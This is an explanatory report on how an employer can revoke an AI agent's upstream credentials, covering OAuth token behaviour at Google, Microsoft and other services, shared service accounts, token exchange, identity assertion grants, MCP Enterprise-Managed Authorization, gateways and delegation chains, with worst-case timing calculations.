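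Sources disagree about whether suspending a Google user revokes their OAuth access. Google's security checklist says that suspension resets the user's OAuth tokens, but Nudge Security, a vendor, wrote in 2023 that the grants remain and become active again when an administrator restores the account. GAT Labs, another vendor, says that suspension doesn't revoke tokens in all cases. Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* doesn't mention OAuth grants. Google may have changed how suspension works since 2023, or "resets" may mean something less than deleting the grant.

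Google's own checklist includes revoking OAuth tokens as a separate step, after suspending the account and before restoring it. An administrator who follows the checklist is protected whichever description of suspension is correct.

Signing a user out is weaker than any of these measures. Google notes in its administrator instructions that resetting a user's sign-in cookies doesn't sign them out of applications.

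#### Microsoft

Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft revised its emergency steps for revoking a user's access on 19 June 2026. An administrator opens the user's page in the Entra admin center, clears "Account enabled", saves, and selects "Revoke sessions". Disabling the account blocks new sign-ins, and revoking the sessions cancels the refresh tokens.

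Microsoft documents a delay of a few minutes for the underlying command, `revokeSignInSessions`. The user then has to sign in again to every application they had approved. If Dana keeps her job and her employer only wants to stop one agent, this disconnects far more than necessary. The revocation is also temporary, because the MCP server can get a new refresh token once Dana signs in again.

A support forum answer, Microsoft Q&A's *Revoking Azure AAD refresh token*, says that administrators can't revoke access tokens but can set their lifetime to between 10 minutes and a day. The claim about revocation is too absolute for some Microsoft products, because applications that support continuous access evaluation, a feature described in the emergency guide, can reject a token in near real time.

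Entra also can't cancel a session that another application created. If Dana signs in to a vendor's connector through Entra and the connector then issues its own session token, disabling her account doesn't directly end that session.

#### GitHub, Slack and Salesforce

An administrator can't apply Google's or Microsoft's rules to GitHub, Slack or Salesforce, which issue their own tokens. Salesforce was able to cancel every Drift token in August 2025, but this doesn't show what happens there when one user's password changes. The team should look up the current answers for each service and record them, with the date, in its list of grants:

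- When does an unused refresh token expire, and does regular use extend it?
- Which tokens does a password change cancel?
- Does suspending a user delete the grant or only block it?
- Can an administrator remove one user's grant to one application, or only the application for everyone?

Vendor summaries can't replace this check. Gajavalli says Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Slack all have revocation endpoints, but the Microsoft command described above cancels all of a user's refresh tokens, while an RFC 7009 request specifies a single token.

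### Testing the old tokens and reading the logs

The team has to test the credential directly against the upstream service. If it calls the GitHub tool through the MCP server and gets the error "401 Unauthorized", the server may have rejected the agent's token while the GitHub token is still valid. Gajavalli recommends that servers label errors from upstream services so that operators know which of the two tokens has failed.

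Each type of token needs its own test. The team tests the access token by sending a harmless request, such as one for Dana's own profile, and the refresh token by using it to request a new access token. If the refresh token works, the revocation has failed, and the team must also revoke the new access token. Because changes can take a few minutes to spread, the team should test a token again at 09:30 if it still works at 09:21.

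A refusal to renew a token doesn't always prove that the grant is gone. Some companies require users of Google's cloud services to sign in again every 1 to 24 hours. When that time runs out, Google refuses the renewal and returns `invalid_grant`, the same main error it returns for a revoked token. A second field in the reply, with a value such as `invalid_rapt`, shows that the sign-in rule caused the refusal. In that case, the team should check the list of connected applications again.

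The logs can show whether anything besides the agent was using the token. Suppose the agent's last call was at 08:58, and GitHub cancelled the grant at 09:20. Requests between those times could have come from the background job, Dana's second agent or a thief. The team compares GitHub's log with the MCP server's. A request that appears only in GitHub's log probably came from a copied token, unless the server's log is incomplete. Any successful request after 09:20 means the revocation didn't work or the team missed a credential.

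This comparison is much easier if the server has kept good records. Gajavalli suggests recording, for each call, the user, the agent's client ID, the tool, the upstream account and the time, along with a number shared by all calls in the same task. The team could then separate the requests made for Dana's first agent from those made for her second.

The team should also look for changes that outlast the token. In its security checklist, Google tells administrators to look for malicious settings, such as mail forwarding. If an attacker used Dana's token to set up forwarding, her mail would keep going to the attacker after Google revoked the token.

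### When 40 people share one account

So far, revoking Dana's grants has affected only Dana and her own agents. The decision to revoke is harder when users share a service account. Suppose the MCP server uses one CRM service account with one key for 40 users, including Dana.

| Action | Users who lose CRM access | Can Dana's agent still reach the CRM through the server? | Does a stolen copy of the key still work? |
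|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Block the agent at the server | 0, but Dana loses this agent | No | Yes |
| Replace the key | 0, apart from any interruption | Yes | No |
| Block the agent and replace the key | 0, apart from any interruption, but Dana loses this agent | No | No |
| Revoke the key without replacing it | 40 | No | No |

Gajavalli says there is no way to revoke one user's access to a shared account without breaking everyone's. This is true at the CRM, but the MCP server can refuse one agent and continue to serve the other 39 users. That is enough only if the server identifies its callers, the agent misbehaved only through the server, and the agent never had access to the key, including through the server's configuration file.

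Replacing the key can also interrupt access. If the operator revokes the old key at 09:20 and installs a new one at 09:50, 40 people lose access for half an hour each, or 20 person-hours in total. If the CRM allows two keys at once, the operator can choose between an outage and a short overlap, as OpenCode's users can. The half-hour outage is usually better if there is evidence that the key was stolen.

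The operator also has to replace the right credential. A Google service account, for example, has a private key that the server uses to request short-lived access tokens. Cancelling one of those tokens achieves little, because anyone with the private key, including the server, can request another.

Splitting the shared service account limits the damage the next time the employer has to revoke a key. With four accounts for 10 users each, revoking one key cuts off 10 people instead of 40, and the employer can limit each account to the customers its group handles. A separate grant for each user would let the employer revoke one person's access without cutting off anyone else, but the employer would have to track 40 grants instead of one account.

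## Can upstream access be made to end when the agent's does?

An employer can make upstream access end within minutes of an administrator disabling the agent, without anyone searching for grants by hand, if its tool servers hold no lasting upstream credentials. Each server instead obtains short-lived tokens as it needs them, and some system checks that the agent is still active before the server gets each one. The upstream service must accept these tokens, and many don't yet.

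### The longest possible delay

Suppose Dana's MCP server asks the employer's identity provider whether her agent is active before it obtains an upstream token. To avoid asking too often, the server reuses a positive answer for c seconds. Each upstream token lasts L seconds, and the server stores no refresh token. The worst case looks like this:

1. Just before 09:00, the server asks about the agent and learns that it is active.
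2. At 09:00, an administrator disables the agent.
3. Just before the saved answer is c seconds old, the server relies on it to obtain another upstream token.
4. That token expires L seconds later. The server asks about the agent again, learns that it is disabled and gets no new token.

Upstream access therefore ends within

c + L seconds

of the revocation. With c = 60 and L = 300, that is 360 seconds, so the server loses access by 09:06.

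| Saved answer lasts (c) | Upstream token lasts (L) | Longest access after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 300 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 300 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 61 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 65 minutes |
| 60 seconds | Any length, with a stored refresh token | No limit |

When tokens last an hour, shortening the cache achieves little. The calculation also rests on some assumptions:

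- The server checks the agent before it obtains any upstream token, including tokens for background jobs and schedules.
- The identity provider's answer reflects the revocation at once. If the change takes d seconds to reach the system that answers, the limit becomes d + c + L.
- The upstream service refuses expired tokens, and its clock agrees with the issuer's.
- The server has no other way in, such as an API key or a service account's private key.

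A stored refresh token removes the limit because the upstream service renews access without checking with the employer. Watson notes that OAuth has no binding rule about when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting".

### Checking the agent before every upstream use

A server that can't avoid keeping a refresh token or an API key can still check the agent before each upstream request:

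1. The server records which agent started each job.
2. Before it sends a request to GitHub, it looks for a positive answer about that agent that is less than c seconds old.
3. If it has none, it asks the identity provider.
4. If the agent is disabled, the server stops the job and sends nothing to GitHub.

With c = 60, the server would stop Dana's background job by 09:01, even though its GitHub token would still work. A 30-minute job would need about 30 checks, regardless of how many bug reports it covers.

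This works with any upstream service because the service, here GitHub, doesn't have to change anything. However, the employer has to trust the MCP server to run the check, and a thief with a copy of the credential can use it without the check.

The server also has to check the status of the agent's account, because the agent-side token expires at 09:40 even if nobody disables the agent. A server that relied on introspecting that token would stop every legitimate job at that time. There is no settled standard for checking the account's status. South describes an experimental extension of SCIM that would give each agent its own record, which an employer could delete much as it deletes a former employee's account.

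The operator must also decide what the server should do if the identity provider doesn't respond. If the server keeps working, a revoked agent's job could keep running for hours during an outage. If it stops, the outage halts every agent in the company.

### Token exchange within one company

With token exchange (RFC 8693), the employer's authorization server can make this decision, so the employer doesn't have to rely on a check inside each MCP server. When Dana's agent looks up an invoice in her employer's own billing service, the exchange could work like this:

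1. The MCP server sends the agent-side token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and requests a billing token.
2. The authorization server validates the agent-side token, checks that Dana and the agent are both active, and applies the employer's policy.
3. It issues a billing token that lasts 300 seconds, with no refresh token.

The billing token could contain these fields:

```json
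{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "billing-api",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "iat": 1791363000,
  "exp": 1791363300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-mcp",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

Dana is still the subject (`sub`). The outer `act` field names the current actor, the MCP server, and the inner one names the agent that called it. The token expires (`exp`) 300 seconds after it is issued (`iat`).

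After 09:00, the authorization server refuses the exchange in step 2. The MCP server's cache no longer matters, so access ends within L (five minutes). This works only if the authorization server checks the agent's account at the exchange. If it checked only the agent-side token's signature and expiry time, it would keep exchanging that token until 09:40, and the last billing token would work until 09:45.

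Long jobs are a problem here too, because once the agent-side token expires, the MCP server has nothing left to exchange, even if the agent is still authorized. A refresh token for the billing service would let the job continue, but it would also remove the time limit on the server's access. A refresh token that works only at the employer's authorization server is safer, provided that the authorization server checks the agent's account every time the token is used.

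*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a system in which the agent itself exchanges its original token for one meant for a company gateway. The original token's audience is the agent's own application. According to the paper, the most common configuration mistake is to check the original token for the gateway's audience, which only the exchanged token has.

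### Identity chaining across companies

Dana's CRM vendor may already trust her employer's identity provider to sign her in, even though it won't accept an access token from her employer. Identity chaining extends that trust to software access. The identity provider issues a signed statement, and the vendor's authorization server issues its own token in exchange.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies one form of this. It notes that an ordinary OAuth consent connects two applications directly, where the identity provider can't see it. In the paper's design, the identity provider helps set up the connection, so it can refuse the connection and keep a record.

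Suppose a gateway at Dana's employer needs CRM access for her:

1. Dana signs in to the gateway through the identity provider, which gives the gateway an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The gateway sends the assertion back to the identity provider and requests a grant for the CRM.
3. The identity provider applies the employer's policy. If it agrees, it issues a grant that names Dana, the CRM's authorization server as the audience, and the ID under which the gateway is registered at the CRM.
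4. The gateway sends the grant to the CRM's authorization server and authenticates with the credentials it has there.
5. The CRM's authorization server checks the signature, the audience and the gateway's ID, and finds Dana's CRM account.
6. It applies the vendor's own policy, perhaps narrowing the scope, and issues a CRM access token.

Dana sees no CRM consent page. The draft recommends that the CRM's authorization server not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the gateway can resubmit the same grant if it is still valid. Otherwise, the gateway has to request a new grant from the identity provider, which may have disabled the agent by then.

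This gives a limit similar to c + L. Suppose a grant lasts G seconds and an access token lasts A seconds. A gateway could obtain a grant just before the revocation and exchange it for an access token just before the grant expires, so access ends within G + A seconds of the revocation. In one of the draft's examples, G is 300 and A is 86,400, so access could continue for 24 hours and 5 minutes. The draft doesn't require these values. If the CRM vendor cut its access tokens to 300 seconds, the limit would be 10 minutes.

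The gateway may also have a refresh token from the identity provider, so it can get new assertions when Dana isn't there to sign in. The limit still applies, because the gateway has to go through the identity provider each time. A refresh token from the CRM would remove the limit.

An ordinary MCP server may not be able to use this design, because the draft requires the exchange to start from an identity assertion and the server usually receives only an agent-side access token. The gateway in the example avoids the problem because Dana signs in to it. Posta, Pathan and Kobler demonstrate this approach in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*. Agentgateway is an open project whose gateway performs both exchanges for agents without their involvement. The sample configuration gets a token for reading items from a demonstration to-do service.

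Stopping only one of Dana's two agents requires more detail in the grant, but the `act` field, which names the actor, is optional. If both agents use the gateway under the same client ID and the gateway doesn't identify the agent to the identity provider, the identity provider can only refuse both or neither. The draft also warns that checking the client ID doesn't authenticate the actor named in `act`.

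### Enterprise-Managed Authorization covers the agent's side only

The Model Context Protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension uses the same kind of grant. The application that runs Dana's agent gets the grant from the employer's identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The protocol's *Identity assertion*, a page for developers using its Python kit, describes the grant as a statement that this user may reach this MCP server through this client.

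The extension therefore controls the client's connection to the MCP server, but not the server's connection to GitHub. If the server already has a refresh token for Dana's GitHub account, that token remains valid when the identity provider stops issuing grants to her agent.

The difference matters less when the upstream service's vendor also runs the MCP server. Linear, which makes project tracking software, supports the extension at its own MCP server and also holds the data behind it. Once the agent's token for the server has expired, no outside company has a credential left to revoke. Jobs the server had already accepted could still continue.

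According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". That is true of new grants, but the MCP server's authorization server may already have issued an access token. If the MCP server validates tokens locally, it will accept that token until it expires, and the extension's page sets no maximum lifetime. With the sample values in the draft by Parecki and colleagues, an agent whose token was issued just before the revocation could keep calling the MCP server for about a day.

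Even so, the extension gives the employer a single list of approved MCP servers and the policy for each, which the core protocol lacks. An administrator looking for a disabled agent's upstream grants can start from that list instead of asking Dana which servers she connected.

### Gateways and token vaults

A gateway can put many tool servers behind one check. Kumar and colleagues describe one in production in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before it existed, each team chose its own authentication, and some used none. When an employee left, somebody had to contact every team separately.

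Their main example is an MCP server for Microsoft's Office 365. When an employee asks an assistant to summarize unread mail, the request works like this:

1. The employee signs in through the company's single sign-on. The gateway obtains an OAuth token, stores it and gives the client only a session handle, a random string that has no use outside the gateway.
2. The client sends the tool call with the handle.
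3. The gateway looks up the stored token, renews it if necessary, and checks that the employee may use the tool.
4. The gateway forwards the call with the right upstream credential, and Microsoft applies the employee's own mailbox permissions.

A nightly job that compiles a team calendar has no employee to sign in for it, so it signs in to the gateway with its own service-account password. If the upstream service takes an API key, an administrator stores the key at the gateway in advance, and the gateway adds it to the job's request without giving the job a copy.

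The gateway also covers employees who use a tool that runs under a shared service account. Before it attaches the account's credential, it checks that the employee may use the account, and it logs both identities.

Disabling an agent at such a gateway ends its access to every server behind the gateway, as long as the agent has no other route to them. The paper reports that getting every team to send its traffic through the gateway was harder than the cryptography. The gateway also wouldn't control a local MCP server on Dana's laptop with an API key in its configuration file.

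The paper lists "central revoke" as an advantage of the gateway but doesn't describe the gateway ending upstream access by revoking tokens at Microsoft or replacing API keys. If the gateway cancels a session handle but keeps the refreshable token behind it, the agent is cut off while the gateway still has upstream access.

The paper describes a design and experience with it, but gives no measurements. It doesn't report how quickly a revocation takes effect, how long the gateway caches tokens or how long the upstream tokens last, so readers can't calculate c + L from it. Its only evidence of results is an anecdote in which one query to the gateway's log answered a security review's question about what every agent had done for every user in the previous month.

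#### One place to steal from

One objection to a gateway is that a thief needs to break into only one system. The thefts from Salesloft and OpenCode show that attackers target stores of other people's credentials. A thief who copies the credentials can also bypass the gateway's checks on agents. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss this risk.

A simple calculation shows what the employer is trading. Suppose 40 users have each connected five upstream services, which makes 200 refresh tokens. They can be on five separate servers with 40 each or all in one gateway. If every store has the same yearly probability p of a break-in, and a thief takes everything in the store, the expected number of stolen tokens per year is

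- five servers: 5 × p × 40 = 200p
- one gateway: p × 200 = 200p

Both setups expose the same number of tokens on average, but one break-in exposes 200 at the gateway and only 40 at a separate server. The gateway exposes fewer on average only if it is harder to break into than the typical server it replaces. That is plausible at a company where some teams had no authentication at all, but a break-in at the gateway would still expose five times as many tokens.

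The type of credential in the store matters more than the number of stores. If the gateway gets every upstream token through an exchange and the tokens last five minutes, a thief finds little that stays useful for long. The thief could still use the gateway's client secret and Dana's identity assertion together to request new grants. Once the company has removed the thief, replaced the secret and made the identity provider reject old assertions, the stolen grants and tokens expire within G + A. Stolen API keys keep working until somebody revokes each one.

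A token vault can also limit the damage by keeping the refresh token and giving an MCP server only access tokens. When the employer disables the agent, the vault stops supplying access tokens, so the server loses access within c + L even though the refresh token still exists. The same limit applies to anyone who steals from the server, but not to someone who steals from the vault. If the vault gives the server an API key instead, the server has a lasting copy.

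### Revocation events

In the designs so far, the server learns about a revocation when it asks. The identity provider could instead notify it. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has a protocol for such notices called the Shared Signals Framework. South describes it as a way to pass on revocations in near real time. For Dana's agent, it could work like this:

1. In advance, the MCP server's operator and the employer agree that the identity provider will send the server security events.
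2. At 09:00, an administrator disables the agent, and the identity provider sends a signed event that identifies it.
3. The server verifies the event, refuses further calls from the agent and stops its jobs and schedules.
4. The server looks up the upstream grants the agent used. If no other active agent relies on Dana's GitHub grant, the server revokes the grant at GitHub and then deletes its tokens.

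The event would let the server distinguish an agent that is gone for good from one that is just idle for the weekend, which token expiry can't do. But the receiver has to carry out steps 3 and 4, and the server must have recorded which agents use which grant. Sending the event straight to GitHub would help less, because GitHub has no record of the agent.

South also describes a related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, in which an identity provider can order an application to end a particular account's session. This suits an agent with its own account, but if the agent works under Dana's account, the command would disconnect her as well.

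Events can arrive late or not at all. If a server relies on events and keeps a refresh token, access usually ends within seconds, but there is no guaranteed limit on how long it can last. Combining events with five-minute tokens keeps the usual speed and limits access to c + L if an event goes missing.

Because timely revocation can't be guaranteed, South suggests limiting some credentials by number of operations as well as by time. An agent that sends ten requests a second could make 3,600 in six minutes. A credential limited to 50 operations would stop it after five seconds. Some system has to count the operations, and if only the gateway does, the limit doesn't apply to a stolen upstream token.

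### Agents that delegate to other agents

Revocation is harder when Dana's agent passes part of a job to another agent. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. South calls the revocation of delegated access "largely unsolved". Revocation is hardest for tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. If Dana withdraws the first agent's access, the issuer may have no record of which other agents hold tokens derived from it, and so can't notify them.

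The Agent Identity Protocol, from Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, is one proposal for such chains. Each token consists of signed blocks:

1. A person's system signs the first block. In the paper's example, it allows search and email, sets a budget of 500 cents and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The first agent adds a block that passes the work to a specialist agent. It allows only search and lowers the budget to 100 cents.
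3. The specialist sends the whole chain to an MCP server with its tool call.
4. The server verifies every signature and confirms that no block adds a permission, raises the budget or extends the expiry time.

No block can extend the expiry time, so all tokens derived from the first block stop working within 30 minutes without the issuer having to find them, however many agents received one.

In practice, nobody can end the chain before the token expires. Version 1 of the protocol relies on tokens that last less than an hour. The identity document that lists an agent's public keys can point to a revocation list, but neither of the two reference implementations checks it. If the employer disables the agent one minute after a 30-minute token is issued, the MCP server can accept the token for another 29 minutes. The budget doesn't work as a running limit either, because the server checks only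 the amount declared in the token and doesn't add up what the agent has spent.

Prakash tested the protocol with six kinds of attack, 100 attempts each, and it rejected all 600. The attacks included forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to gain extra permissions. None used a token from an agent whose access had been revoked early. Verification added about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call, but everything ran on a single computer, so the tests don't show how the protocol would perform between companies.

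The chain also ends at the MCP server. GitHub doesn't read these tokens, so the server still needs a GitHub credential, and that credential doesn't expire with the chain.

### What the upstream service has to support

| Design | Longest upstream access after revocation | What the upstream service must do | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before every use | c for the server itself; no limit for a stolen refresh token or API key | Nothing | Works with any service, but the server's developer has to build it |
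| Token exchange | L, if the authorization server checks the agent each time | Trust the employer's authorization server | Mostly services that the employer runs itself |
| Identity assertion grant used upstream | G + A | Trust the employer's identity provider, accept the grant and issue no refresh token | Early; depends on both the identity provider and the service |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | No limit, because it covers only access to the MCP server | Nothing | Some MCP clients and servers |
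| Gateway or token vault | Depends on the credentials it holds | Nothing for stored keys; more for exchanged tokens | Works with any service |
| Shared Signals events | Usually seconds; no limit if an event is lost and the server has a refresh token | Offer a way to revoke the stored grant | The employer has to ask each vendor |
| Agent Identity Protocol | No limit, unless the upstream service checks the chain | Verify the chain | Reference code in Python and Rust |

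The identity assertion grant is the most promising of these for outside services, but it is new. Its specification, by Parecki and colleagues, was still a working draft in October 2026. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the MCP extension based on the grant was stable. According to the announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's VS Code supported it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it at their MCP servers. Slack was still adding support.

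Support for the extension varies. Anthropic described its version as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers, with a waiting list. Posta and colleagues, who work for Okta and the gateway company Solo.io, say Okta's service is in early access and list Atlassian, Figma and Linear among the companies still working on the specification. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, can accept these grants experimentally but can't yet issue them. The extension is never active by default, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, so an employer has to confirm that its client, identity provider and MCP server all support it.

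Neither list of companies includes GitHub or Salesforce. A vendor that accepts the grant at its MCP server may not accept it at its ordinary API, where another company's MCP server would need it. For services that accept only their own refresh tokens or API keys, Dana's employer can make its MCP server stop using the credential within a minute, but somebody still has to revoke it by hand.
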